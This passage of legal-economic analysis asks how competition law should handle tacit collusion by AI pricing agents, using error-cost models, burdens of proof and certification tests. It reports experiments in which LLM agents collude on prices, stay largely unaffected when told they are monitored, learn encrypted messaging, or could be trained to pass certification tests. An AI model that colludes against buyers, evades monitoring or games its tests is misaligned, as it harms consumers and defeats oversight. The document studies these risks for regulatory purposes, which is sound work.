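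Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that people lose an implicit "constraint-right" when a technology removes the cost or difficulty that protected it. For example, nobody needs a law against looking through the side of a closed bag, because onlookers cannot do it. That protection works much like a legal right until someone invents a cheap scanner. Because no statute mentions such rights, lawmakers may notice them only after they have gone. Surden therefore wants lawmakers to look for them before a new technology spreads and to decide openly which ones deserve legal protection.

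Surden asks whether an obstacle had been protecting something valuable, and lawmakers can conclude that it had not. An old obstacle may have blocked harmless or useful conduct along with harmful conduct, so Surden suggests that a replacement should target only the harmful conduct. Under Kerr's theory, by contrast, judges should aim for the earlier level of police power, whether or not anybody chose it.

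That is a weakness if the earlier balance was wrong. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, points out that people who have seen modern police states may worry more about the collection of personal data than Americans did in the eighteenth century. Restoring the old balance would ignore this change. Historians also know little about some of the old practices, such as when officials could search a wagon.

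Slobogin also objects that judges can choose different starting points. In the eighteenth century, anyone on the road could tell from the smoke which part of a house was warm, so a court trying to restore that world might have allowed thermal cameras. Kerr replies in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that the starting point can be any time before the technology arrived. He concedes that the theory frames the debate without settling which side should win. This makes the theory more useful for describing how judges reason than for finding the right rule.

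Courts may also misunderstand a technology that is still changing. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone was not a search, and it took 39 years to reverse itself. Its 2001 decision requiring a warrant for thermal cameras applied at least while the devices were not in general public use. Within a decade, heat-sensing thermometers cost about $50, and Kerr was unsure whether the police still needed a warrant. Such a rule withdraws legal protection just as the practical obstacle to surveillance disappears.

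Kerr argues that courts should usually wait until a technology has settled down and let legislatures act in the meantime. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected this approach, calling changing times a "feeble excuse for disregard of duty". Either could cite *Chatrie*. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Court ruled, Google had moved the data onto users' phones and could no longer supply it. Alito, who had made the argument about cost in *Jones*, dissented partly because he thought the procedure was already obsolete and the Court should proceed cautiously. But waiting had left thousands of searches without a clear rule. The decision still matters for other apps that record where their users go, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives Starbucks's app as an example.

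### Where the comparison with antitrust fails

An antitrust court that tried equilibrium adjustment would want to restore the amount of tacit collusion that existed before pricing software. Nobody measured that amount, and buyers might reasonably object that it was already too high. The court would also face Donald Turner's question of what to order the firms to do, whereas in the privacy cases the order is simple because the police can get a warrant or do without the data.

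The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not protect people from a private company that uses agents to assemble files on them from public records. Easterbrook's argument that high prices attract new competitors does not help either, because a new competitor cannot undo the harm once the information is out.

One person can split a cash payment to stay under a reporting threshold without a rival, and a ban on doing so is easy to obey. The closest innocent explanation to a shared rise in costs is that a shop really does take in $9,000 a day.

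Coordination is often welcome in public comments, unlike in pricing. Campaign groups have long supplied their members with letters to sign, and a law against similar comments would silence people who hold the same view. The harm in 2017 came from comments filed under invented names or under real people's names without their consent, so an investigator needs to know whether the named person exists and agreed to the comment, not whether the senders coordinated.

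The group test for shareholders is closest to the antitrust rule, since both distinguish joint action from parallel decisions. But investors who form a group only have to disclose it, whereas rivals who fix prices commit a crime, so a false positive does less harm under the group test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that wrongly requiring a disclosure does a tenth as much harm as missing a real group. The threshold formula then gives 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. Early disclosure does hurt investors, because other traders can bid up the shares before they finish buying. Even so, regulators could justify asking investors whose agents trade in parallel to disclose their holdings on much weaker evidence than they would need to prosecute price-fixing.

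## Recalculating the error costs for AI agents

Suppose the two firms in the competition authority's invented case hand their pricing to AI agents. With human managers, the prior was 10%, a false negative cost 1, a false positive cost 3 and the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4. The probability of harm came to 31%, far below the threshold of 75%, so the authority permitted the conduct. Most of those numbers rested on assumptions about people. The authority can redo the calculation for agents in five steps:

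1. Name the assumption about people that supports the tolerance.
2. Find the quantity in the calculation that the assumption fixes.
3. Update that quantity from evidence about agents.
4. Recompute the probability of harm and the threshold.
5. Change one quantity at a time to see which of them decides the result.

For tacit collusion, the assumptions and quantities match up roughly like this:

| Assumption about people | Quantity it fixes |
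|---|---|
| Rivals seldom manage to coordinate without talking | The prior |
| High prices collapse before they do much damage | The cost of a false negative, H |
| Serious cases leave messages or witnesses | The likelihood ratio of the evidence |
| A ban would stop firms from responding sensibly to rivals | The cost of a false positive, F |
| Investigators have to work out what managers were thinking | The cost of enforcement |

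Matching each assumption to a quantity helps avoid counting the same fact twice. If agents reach a high price more often than people do, the prior goes up, but the harm in each market goes up only if the price also rises further or stays high for longer.

### Updating the five quantities

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues recommend that regulators assume by default that agents like theirs will collude. That amounts to a prior close to 100%, which their experiments cannot support. They gave every seller an agent and let the agents see each other's prices, but in a real market some sellers may still rely on people or negotiate prices in private.

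Suppose that in 60% of markets where one firm uses a pricing agent, its rivals do too. Suppose also that the firms can see each other's prices in half of those markets, and that the agents coordinate in half of the markets where prices are visible. The prior probability of coordination in a randomly chosen market where a firm uses an agent is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If the authority looks only at markets where it already knows that all the sellers use agents and post their prices, the prior is 50%. The German petrol study supports choosing cases this way, since margins rose in two-station markets only when both stations had adopted pricing software.

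The harm depends on how far prices rise and for how long. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents with the same data raised prices by 22%, but by only 7% when one of them could not see its rival's past prices. If buyers would spend $100 million a year at competitive prices, a 7% rise that lasts one year costs them $7 million, ignoring any purchases they give up. A 22% rise that lasts seven years, the median duration for convicted international cartels, costs them $154 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for agents, partly because companies may replace a model long before seven years have passed. Raising H from 1 to 2 is a modest guess within a very wide range.

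Price data will probably become weaker evidence. In the original example, rivals raised their prices on the same day in 80% of harmful cases and 20% of innocent ones. Agents that reprice every hour will often respond to higher wholesale costs on the same day without colluding. Agents that start with high prices and then cut them, as some of Lee's did, can collude without ever raising prices together. If the figures became 60% and 50%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.2.

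Messages between agents would help only if investigators could read them. Gal and Padilla cite an experiment at Google Brain, an AI research group, in which programs taught themselves to encrypt messages so that other programs could not read them.

The cost of a false positive could go up or down. Sethi expects it to fall, because courts could target just the collusive part of a program. Gal and Padilla are less confident. A program that has learned from experience may have no separate collusive part to remove, so the company might have to give up the whole program and what it saved on staff and stock. The example therefore leaves F at 3.

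Enforcement costs could also rise or fall. Rerunning a program may cost little, but investigators may need software from several companies, and experts to interpret the results. Gal and Padilla cite Jonathan Baker's 2003 estimate that the benefits of antitrust enforcement as a whole are at least 50 times its costs. That overall estimate does not show that the benefits of a new kind of investigation would exceed its costs.

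### Ability against concealment

With a prior of 50% and an H of 2, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%. If the old evidence keeps its likelihood ratio of 4, the probability of harm is 80%, and the authority should condemn conduct that it used to permit. If the ratio falls to 1.2, the probability is about 55%, and the authority should still permit the conduct. The authority therefore has more reason to condemn the conduct when agents are better at colluding, but less reason when they also leave less evidence.

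The higher prior changes the result from permitting to condemning. Raising it to 50% would be enough even if H had stayed at 1, because the resulting probability of 80% is above the old threshold of 75%. If only H had doubled, the threshold would have fallen to 60%, still above the unchanged probability of 31%.

The decision changes back to permitting the conduct only because the evidence is weaker, and it is a close call. With a ratio of 1.2, the authority should condemn the conduct if the prior is above 56%, or if a false positive costs less than 2.4 instead of 3. An order that left most of a program's useful features in place could therefore reverse the decision without new evidence of harm.

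When people set the prices, the authority permits the conduct and loses an average of 0.1 per case. When agents set them and same-day price rises are still informative, an authority that condemns firms only when they raise prices on the same day loses 0.5 per case. When same-day price rises stop being informative, the authority has to permit everything and loses 1.0 per case, ten times its loss from the same decision with human managers.

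### The value of a test

Better evidence would reduce that loss. Suppose the authority can run copies of the agents in a simulated market, and that this test catches 90% of harmful agents but wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of harm from 50% to 86%. A pass lowers it to 11%. The authority should therefore condemn the agents that fail and permit those that pass:

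| Policy | Loss from false negatives | Loss from false positives | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit all | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Condemn all | 0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Condemn those that fail the test | 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.15 × 3 = 0.225 | 0.325 |

The test saves 0.675 per case compared with permitting everything, so it is worth using if it costs less than that. If the two petrol stations overcharge by 10 cents a gallon, they do about $195 of harm a day, or $71,000 a year. If H stands for one year of that harm, the test saves about $24,000 per case. Running the agents might cost a few hundred dollars, but economists and lawyers could easily charge more than $24,000 for a single case. A test that the authority designs once and uses on thousands of stations is much easier to justify.

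With the human numbers, an equally accurate test would have been worthless. A failed test would have raised the probability of harm from 10% to 40%, still below the 75% threshold, so the authority would have ignored the result.

Both of the test's error rates are invented, and nobody has measured how accurate a real test would be. Sethi is optimistic that experts can recognise collusive software, and calls a program that always charges 0.998 times its rival's price an unambiguous case, because it follows price rises upwards and answers price cuts at once. But if both sellers used it, each would keep undercutting the other by 0.2%, and the price would fall by 18% after 100 adjustments. The same program could help to keep prices high if the rival saw no point in cutting its price because the program would always undercut it. An expert who read only the code could therefore wrongly flag the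 program as collusive or wrongly clear it.

The test does not have to be very good in this example. It would beat permitting everything if it caught more than 22.5% of harmful agents while still wrongly flagging 15% of harmless ones. The authority's orders also don't have to work perfectly. With the original error rates, the test is worthwhile, before counting its cost, if those orders prevent more than a quarter of the harm.

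### When algorithms justify stricter or laxer rules

Gal and Padilla offer four general principles for revising competition law. If algorithms are more likely than people to make decisions that harm competition, the rules should become stricter, for example by presuming the conduct illegal or making that presumption harder to rebut. If algorithms are more likely to help competition, the rules should become more lenient. When algorithms make it cheaper for authorities to examine individual cases, the law should rely more on presumptions that firms can rebut and less on bans that allow no defence. When firms' use of algorithms makes enforcement more expensive, it may make sense to shift towards such bans.

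Gal and Padilla qualify their principle about harmful decisions with "all else equal". This condition fails in the example because agents make harm more likely and evidence weaker at the same time. The principle alone favours a stricter rule, but an authority with only price data should permit the conduct.

The principle about expensive enforcement does not resolve this. A rule that avoids examining each case could either ban everything or permit everything. With a prior of 50%, the error cost per case is 1.0 for permitting everything and 1.5 for banning everything. A ban is the better blanket rule only if the prior is above 60%.

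### Ranges and regret

An authority that cannot defend a prior of exactly 50% can still ask how high the prior would have to be. If F stays at 3, it should condemn the conduct when the prior is above these levels:

| Evidence | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel prices set by agents (ratio of 1.2) | 71% | 56% | 38% |
| Parallel prices set by people (ratio of 4) | 43% | 27% | 16% |
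| A failed test (ratio of 6) | 33% | 20% | 11% |

Suppose the authority thinks H is about 2 and the prior is between 30% and 60%. If the agents fail the test, the authority can condemn them wherever the prior lies in that range. If its only evidence is their parallel prices, the decision depends heavily on the exact prior.

Sometimes the authority's uncertainty is too wide for a single range to be useful. It can then compare how badly each policy might turn out. Regret is the extra loss from a policy compared with the best policy for the situation that turns out to be real. The table below covers three situations, with F at 3 in each and the cost of the test left out:

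| Policy | Agents resemble people (prior 10%, H = 1) | Revised example (prior 50%, H = 2) | Severe harm (prior 80%, H = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit all | 0 | 0.68 | 2.07 |
| Condemn all | 2.60 | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| Condemn those that fail the test | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret from testing is 0.32, compared with more than 2 for either of the other policies. This makes testing a safe choice for an authority that has no idea which situation it faces. But regret does not depend on how likely each situation is. If the authority has ruled out severe harm and is more than 68% sure that agents resemble people, it should permit everything.

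### When firms respond to the rule

Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) compares courts with doctors. A sensible doctor weighs what surgery would do to a sick patient and to a healthy one, rather than operating whenever a patient is more likely than not to be ill. Kaplow adds that the comparison is weaker when a legal rule affects how people behave beforehand. More firms may collude if an authority becomes reluctant to punish them, whereas a hospital's reluctance to operate does not make more people ill.

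Suppose 100 firms use pricing agents, half of them harmful, and the authority tests them all. After it condemns a few firms, 40 of the 50 with harmful agents switch them off. That leaves 10 harmful agents and 50 harmless ones, so the prior probability of harm falls to 17%. A failed test now raises that probability to only 55%, below the threshold of 60%. An authority that considered each case by itself would stop condemning firms that failed, and the 40 firms could switch their agents back on.

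The authority should therefore judge the rule by its effect on all 100 firms. The total loss is 24.5 with the rule in force and 40 firms deterred, and 100 if the authority permits everything. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow, 2011) modelled both the harmful and the useful conduct that a rule discourages. It found that the best standard of proof is very different from one based on the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

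Firms with harmless agents also respond to the test. A firm that gives up a useful program because it fears failing the test loses as much as a firm that the authority wrongly condemns. For every 10% of harmless firms that do this, the expected loss per case rises by about 0.13. If more than 53% did, the test would be worse than permitting everything.

This cost would not appear in court records, which could even be misleading about it. Kaplow points out that a stricter standard of proof can lead courts to find more innocent people liable. Suppose a 15% risk of wrongly failing the test leads half of the 50 harmless firms to give up their software. The authority then wrongly condemns about four of the 25 that remain. If a better test cuts the risk to 10% and all 50 firms keep their software, the authority wrongly condemns five. The better test leads to more mistakes in court, but 25 more firms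 use software that does no harm.

How an authority finds its cases also matters. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow finds important differences between investigating particular harmful acts and auditing a random selection. In the market illustration, the prior was 50% for markets the authority had reason to suspect and 15% for markets chosen at random. A failed test raises these to 86% and 51%. If each case is considered on its own, a failed test justifies condemnation only in the suspected markets.

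Companies are easier to deter than their agents. When Riemer and colleagues told their pricing agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, the average profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance. When they told the agents only that someone would monitor their thoughts, the gain stayed at 0.44. A rule will therefore work mainly by persuading companies to choose, train or instruct their agents differently.

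### Should the law treat software like a person?

Some lawyers object that agents should not face stricter rules than people who do the same thing. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, gave the best-known version of this argument while acting chair of the FTC. Ohlhausen imagined a desert town in 1970 whose three petrol stations are the only ones for 150 miles. Every Monday at 6 a.m., one owner raises the price by five cents, waits to see whether the others follow, and lowers it again at 10 a.m. Ohlhausen argued that even if the others eventually follow and the price stays high, nobody has broken the law, because there is "no sensible remedy".

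The owners could coordinate more easily if they bought binoculars to read each other's signs, but Ohlhausen saw no reason to ban binoculars. She viewed a single firm's pricing algorithm the same way.

Ohlhausen also suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". In the speech, Ohlhausen used this to argue for liability when competitors give their confidential pricing plans to the same outside adviser. If Bob isn't allowed to use those plans to tell everyone what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. Lawyers have since turned the line into a general test of equal treatment, which fits Ohlhausen's broader conclusion that using algorithms within existing antitrust rules is unlikely to create new kinds of liability.

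Riemer and colleagues call it a "category error" to treat agents as equivalent to human executives. Gal and Padilla say more cautiously that the same conduct can have very different effects on competition when an algorithm is responsible for it. Terrell McSweeny (2017), another FTC commissioner, had made a similar point the day before Ohlhausen's speech. She said that reacting faster to more data is usually good, but that the effects on consumers are less straightforward when the reaction is to set a price.

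The authority can treat Bob and an agent equally, by applying the same formula to both, and still reach different decisions because the probability of harm is 31% for Bob and 80% for the agent. Ohlhausen's own argument depends partly on how likely harm is. In the speech, Ohlhausen says that informal coordination often breaks down when products differ, costs differ or sales are infrequent, and that this is fortunate for everyone. If agents could overcome those obstacles, permitting the conduct would do more harm than Ohlhausen assumed.

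The argument about remedies is harder to answer. Even when the probability of harm is 80%, condemning the conduct is worthwhile only if the authority's order prevents at least 37.5% of the harm. Sethi replies that binoculars only collect information, whereas a pricing algorithm also contains rules for responding to it, and a court can ban the harmful rules. This works well for a program whose rules a programmer wrote. An agent running on a language model has no such list of rules, so a court would have to describe the forbidden behaviour and rely on tests to check that it had stopped.

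There is also a practical case for equal treatment. A rule that covered only software would not apply to the large petrol chains in Melbourne, whose human staff raised margins by about 30%, but it could catch two small stations that did the same with a cheap agent. Companies could also try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every price the agent suggested. A rule for any pricing method that investigators can rerun and test would be fairer. It would apply mostly to software, but only because people are hard to test.

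### Useful software and thin evidence

Critics of stricter rules also worry about losing software that lowers costs. The petrol stations show how large those savings would have to be to justify leniency. Suppose that pricing software saves drivers s dollars a day by predicting demand, and that a harmful version also overcharges them, doing $195 of harm. If the authority bans a harmless version, drivers lose s, so F is s. If it permits a harmful version, they lose $195 but keep the savings, so H is 195 − s. The threshold formula then gives:

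p* = s / 195

A threshold of 60% therefore assumes savings of $117 a day, or about 6 cents a gallon on the stations' 2,000 gallons. If the software saves only 2 cents a gallon, the threshold falls to about 21%, and even the weak price data would justify a ban. These figures leave out the harmless firms that give up their software out of caution, and including them would raise the threshold. Still, a company that defends its software as useful should be able to estimate its savings, while no one can yet estimate the prior.

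The lack of field evidence is a more serious problem. An authority could reasonably want to wait for public data on prices set by language models, but permitting everything in the meantime is also a decision that can cause harm.

Suppose the authority thinks agents are as likely to resemble people as to fit the revised example. Suppose also that all the losses build up evenly over seven years. For each year the authority waits, the average regret per case is about 0.05 if it permits everything and about 0.02 if it tests, before counting the cost of the test. Testing is therefore the better policy while the authority waits, provided it can drop the test if the data show that agents are mostly harmless.

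If the authority adopted the test now and could not drop it later, the average regret over the seven years would be 0.16. Permitting everything would then be better, as long as good data were likely to arrive within about three years. Easterbrook's concern about mistaken rules that outlast the evidence for them therefore applies most in this case. However, testing would also produce some of that data, because the authority would have to examine the agents that companies use.

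## Fixed rules, case-by-case standards and burdens of proof

A lawmaker who has decided to restrict pricing agents can write the restriction as a rule or a standard. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, as with a 30 mph speed limit, whereas a court decides afterwards what a standard such as "drive reasonably" required of a particular driver. A rule for pricing agents might ban companies from giving them a competitor's unpublished data, while a standard might ban using them to restrict competition unreasonably.

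A 30 mph speed limit is easy to apply but crude, because it prohibits driving at 35 mph on an empty, dry road but allows 30 mph in thick fog. Lawmakers could reduce these mistakes by setting a lower limit for fog, which would make the law more complicated, but it would still be a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the choice of how detailed a law should be from the choice of whether to determine its content before or after people act.

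### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to write because lawmakers have to decide in advance what people should do. Standards take more work to apply because courts and anyone trying to obey the law have to work it out each time. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often.

Suppose a rule costs 50 to write and each case then costs 1 to decide, while a standard costs nothing to write and 3 per case. With n cases, the rule is cheaper if:

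50 + n < 3n

This is true beyond 25 cases. If the rule is crude enough to add an error cost of 1 per case, the figure rises to 50. If it adds 2 or more, the rule is never worthwhile, however common the conduct is.

Companies apply the law when they ask their lawyers whether an agent is legal, so these consultations count as well as lawsuits. If ten disputes reach court, the rule costs 60 and the standard 30. If another 200 companies each spend 0.1 on checking the rule or 0.5 on interpreting the standard, the rule's total rises to 80 and the standard's to 130.

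People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. Agents may have more trouble with general instructions than with fixed limits. When Riemer and colleagues told their DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion, the average price went up. A company that withholds certain data from its agent does not depend on the agent's judgement.

Courts can gradually turn a standard into rules. Manne describes the American antitrust statutes as imprecise standards that left the details to judges. If the first ten cases under a standard cost 3 each, and the precedents bring later cases down to 1, the total for n cases, where n is at least ten, is 20 + n, which is always less than the 50 + n of a rule written in advance. But later cases cost less only if they resemble the first ten, and companies have to guess what the law requires until courts have decided those first cases.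 A court's early mistake can also deter useful innovations by companies that were never in court, as Frederick Beckner and Steven Salop warn in a 1999 article that Manne quotes.

### Do agents suit rules?

Agents make some conduct more frequent and more uniform. Setting a price in Lee's experiment cost a fraction of a cent, and every Claude agent opened at the same price. If thousands of shops use copies of one model with similar instructions, a rule that fits one shop will probably fit most of them. But agents running on other models behaved very differently in the same market, so a rule based on one model's behavior could be wrong for other models.

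Companies also change models. In a passage that Manne quotes, Ehrlich and Posner wrote that an important cost of rules is the expense of updating them as the economy and technology change. They thought standards were much less likely to go out of date.

Suppose there are 20 cases a year, and the rule makes no mistakes in its first year, but its error cost then grows by 0.5 per case each year. Compared with the standard, the rule saves 40 in the first year, 30 in the second, 20 in the third and 10 in the fourth. If each new version costs 50, lawmakers would do best to replace the rule every three years, saving an average of about 13 a year after that cost.

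If new models made the error cost grow by 2 per case each year, the rule would save 40 in its first year and nothing in its second, so it would never recover the 50 it cost to write. With 100 cases a year, however, it would save 200 in the first year, so rewriting it every year would be worthwhile. The case for a rule over a standard therefore gets stronger as the conduct becomes more frequent and weaker as the models change faster. Lawmakers can avoid some of this conflict by writing rules about things that stay the same when a company switches models, such as which data the agent receives and how long the company keeps its records.

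### When to presume harm, and when to bar rebuttal

A presumption can combine a fixed starting point with some attention to the individual case. *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop 2017) defines a presumption as an inference from one fact to another. For example, if rivals' agents can see each other's prices, a court might infer that the rivals are coordinating. If the presumption is rebuttable, the rivals can offer evidence that they are not coordinating. If it is irrebuttable, they can dispute only whether their agents can see each other's prices, so the presumption works much like a rule.

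Gal and Padilla would presume conduct illegal when the harmful explanation is sufficiently more plausible than the innocent one, and legal when the reverse is true. When the two are about equally plausible, they would presume neither.

A stronger presumption should take more evidence to overcome. In Salop's example, conduct of a certain kind is twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial, so the prior probability of harm is 67%, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The defendant then needs evidence that favours innocence by more than two to one. Evidence that favours it by three to one would lower the probability of harm to 40%, and the defendant should win.

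A defendant can also challenge the basis for the presumption. If a company shows that its agent never received any rival's prices, the reason for suspecting coordination disappears and the presumption "bursts like a bubble", as Salop puts it. If the company admits that its agent saw the prices but shows that the agent responded competitively, the presumption still has some force, and the court has to weigh it against the company's evidence.

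Gal and Padilla would make a presumption of illegality irrebuttable when gathering and assessing rebuttal evidence costs more than the false positives it could prevent. They would do the same for a presumption of legality when the evidence costs more than the false negatives it could prevent. The ban on naked price-fixing is already an irrebuttable presumption of illegality.

Gal and Padilla's condition allows rebuttal too readily when the evidence is unreliable. In the severe case from the previous calculation, the prior was 80% and both errors cost 3. Condemning every agent had an expected cost of 0.6 per case, all from false positives, so they would allow rebuttal by any evidence that costs less than 0.6. But the simulated-market test, which was sometimes wrong, cut the total loss only to 0.33. A test that cost 0.4 would meet their condition but not be worth using, because it would save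 only 0.27. Salop takes reliability into account, and would make a presumption irrebuttable if the evidence, or the court's ability to interpret it, were poor enough.

The law's tolerance of tacit collusion works much like an irrebuttable presumption of legality, because proof of high prices alone cannot overcome it. That presumption made sense in the example with human managers, because permitting everything cost only 0.1 per case and few investigations cost so little. With agents, permitting everything cost 1.0 and the test saved 0.675. On those invented figures, lawmakers should keep the presumption but let an authority rebut it by showing that an agent failed the test.

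### Evidence that only the company has

The party that a presumption favours does not have to produce all the evidence. American courts distinguish the burden of production, a duty to bring enough evidence to keep an issue open, from the burden of persuasion, a duty to convince the court. Salop notes that a party may bear the burden of production because it has better access to the evidence.

A company that uses a pricing agent usually has the agent's instructions and past prices, and may have the model. If the authority would have to spend 0.5 to reconstruct what the company could hand over for 0.1, placing the burden of proof on the company saves 0.4 per case.

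A company's failure to produce its records can also be evidence that its agent is harmful. Suppose that 90% of companies with harmless agents would produce them, but only 20% of those with harmful agents would. Missing records are then eight times as likely if the agent is harmful, and they raise the probability that it is harmful from 50% to 89%. This inference depends on companies having a duty to keep the records. If only 40% of companies with harmless agents had kept and could produce them, missing records would raise the probability to 57%, which is below the 60% threshold in the agent example.

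Placing the burden on the company also has risks. Gal and Padilla cite an argument by Erik Hovenkamp and Steven Salop that the side with cheaper access to evidence, or more at stake, may skew the outcome by choosing which evidence to produce. A company could run 50 simulations and submit only the three that looked most competitive. It should therefore have to hand over the agent and its full records, not just its own test results. A small petrol station that rents its agent from a software company may have neither, so the duty would have to cover the software company too.

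### Choosing the burden of proof for its effects

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow argues that whether a defendant more likely than not broke the law is the wrong question when the law's purpose is to influence what people do before they reach court. The strength of the evidence that courts require matters because it changes the penalty that people expect:

expected penalty = chance of investigation × chance of liability × penalty

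Gary Becker's reasoning about fines implies that a company will do something if it would gain more than the expected penalty. When courts accept weaker evidence, the expected penalty rises for both harmful and harmless conduct, so companies do less of each.

In one of Kaplow's examples, the expected penalty for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110. This changes the decision only for people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm, stopping it is worth about 195, because the gain of about 105 that the person gives up also counts. Meanwhile, the expected penalty for a harmless act rises from 10 to 12, which stops acts worth about 11 each. Courts should accept the weaker evidence if:

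N₁ × (h − b₁) > N₂ × b₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of harmful and harmless acts that the change stops, h is the harm from each harmful act, and b₁ and b₂ are what people would have gained from each harmful and each harmless act. If the change stops eight harmful acts and 50 harmless ones, the gain is 1,560 and the loss is 550, so the change is worthwhile.

This condition depends on how many people would change their behaviour, not on the probability that a particular defendant is guilty, which the simple threshold formula uses. If 1,000 companies earn so much from harmful agents that no likely penalty would stop them, accepting weaker evidence would convict more of them without preventing any harm.

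The costs of error also change with the burden of proof. When the expected penalty for harmless conduct is low, only companies with little to gain give it up. At an expected penalty of 10, each harmless act given up is worth about 10, and at 60, about 60. In a shorter 2011 article, Kaplow therefore calls it unsatisfactory to treat the costs of false positives and false negatives as constants, as the simple formula does with F and H.

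### Deciding whether to deploy an agent

Suppose that a harmful agent would raise a company's yearly profit by $70,000 and a harmless one by $40,000. The authority investigates 10% of companies each year, and the penalty is $1 million. The evidence that courts require then determines which agents are worth using:

| Evidence required | Chance of liability, harmful agent | Expected penalty | Chance of liability, harmless agent | Expected penalty |
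|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 97% | $97,000 | 45% | $45,000 |
| Moderate | 90% | $90,000 | 15% | $15,000 |
| Strong | 60% | $60,000 | 3% | $3,000 |

If courts accept weak evidence, companies use neither harmful nor harmless agents. If courts insist on strong evidence, companies use both. A moderate requirement works best, because companies that know what their agents do will then use only the harmless ones.

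If liability deters every company from deploying harmful agents, any company that a court finds liable is innocent. A court that required guilt to be more likely than not would acquit them all, and harmful agents would become profitable again. Kaplow points out that a system with perfect deterrence and rare mistakes has no correct findings of liability. Every finding would be correct in a system where everyone behaved harmfully, even if courts punished people at random.

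The example shows why courts resist choosing a burden of proof in this way, since few judges would knowingly punish an innocent company to deter others. *Evidence Probability and the Burden of Proof* criticises Kaplow's proposal and defends what it describes as the courts' existing practice of comparing how plausible each side's account is. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, similarly treats "more likely than not" as a ratio between probabilities instead of a fixed 50% threshold. Suppose a court thinks there is a 45% chance that two agents coordinated, a 30% chance that costs rose and a 25% chance of some other innocent explanation. The plaintiff's account falls short of 50% but is more likely than either alternative.

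Kaplow's method also requires information that is hard to get, as Kaplow acknowledges. Nobody knows, for example, how many companies would stop using a pricing agent if the expected penalty rose by $10,000. The method is therefore more useful to lawmakers designing a penalty than to a judge deciding a case.

Lawmakers may be able to avoid much of the conflict by having the authority check more companies. Kaplow finds that greater enforcement effort can substitute for weaker proof requirements. Weaker requirements deter more of the conduct that is useful, while greater effort costs more to run. If the authority investigated 20% of companies and courts required strong evidence, the expected penalty would be $120,000 for a harmful agent and $6,000 for a harmless one. This would deter harmful agents with far fewer wrongful penalties than the moderate requirement. The extra checks may be affordable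 if investigators can rerun software cheaply.

The simple formula works better when an authority decides whether a company may use an agent in future. Kaplow puts licences, merger approvals and injunctions in this category because the decision permits or prevents the conduct. The authority can then weigh the average harm and benefit by their probabilities. A driving examiner should be surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. Similarly, an authority could demand more reassurance about an agent that sets prices for a national chain than about one that serves a single shop. The earlier calculations therefore suit an order to stop using an agent better than a fine for having used it. Licensing decisions still affect earlier behaviour, though, because developers may not build a useful agent if they expect the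 authority to refuse it.

Many companies will not know which kind of agent they have. Under the moderate requirement, a company that thinks its agent is as likely to be harmless as not expects to gain $55,000 from deploying it and to pay $52,500 in penalties, so it would deploy the agent for an average profit of $2,500. If it could first find out for certain, it would deploy the agent only if it were harmless, for an average profit of $12,500. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $10,000 for a reliable test, even if no law requires one.

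That incentive disappears if the law punishes only companies that knew their agents were harmful. The same company could then deploy its agent untested and expect to keep the full $55,000. A test would have a 50% chance of costing it $70,000 a year, so it would be better off not testing.

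## Tests, presumptions and laws that could replace the tolerance

If a law punishes companies only when they knew their agents were harmful, companies have a reason not to test their agents. Lawmakers could remove that reason by forbidding companies to use an agent until it has passed a test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes this for AI agents that reason before making market decisions. Riemer and colleagues propose that regulators treat the use of such an agent as a sign that the company intends to collude, unless the company shows that the agent behaves competitively.

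### Certification before use

Riemer and colleagues set conditions for the test but leave its full design to others. The scenarios must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them. Examiners must judge an agent by its prices and profits, not its stated reasons. They must also test it against varied opponents, including copies of itself and agents already known to collude or compete. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions. A company that added instructions, retrained the model or interfered with its internal workings would lose the certificate, much as altering a product can void its safety certificate.

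A test that certified pricing agents on profits alone could pass agents that price far above the competitive level. When Riemer and colleagues told their DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion and gave them Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, the profit gain fell to 0.013, almost exactly the competitive level. But the agents earned little because they had driven customers away with an average price of 2.07, above even the monopoly price of 1.925. Another version of the agents had the same profit gain at an average price of 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.473. Only the second version deserves to be certified, so Riemer and colleagues would also require sensible pricing near the competitive level.

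They made the second version by changing the model's internal activity. First they replayed earlier games from each round to find the decisions that did most to raise or lower later profits. They calculated the difference in activity between the 50 most collusive decisions and the 50 most competitive ones, and shifted the model's activity in the competitive direction while it wrote its reasoning. The same method worked with three sellers, with higher price scales and in larger models from another family. An agent that could pass is therefore feasible, at least in a simulated market. But a company could remove such a light adjustment as easily as add it, so Riemer and colleagues want certified changes to be difficult to reverse.

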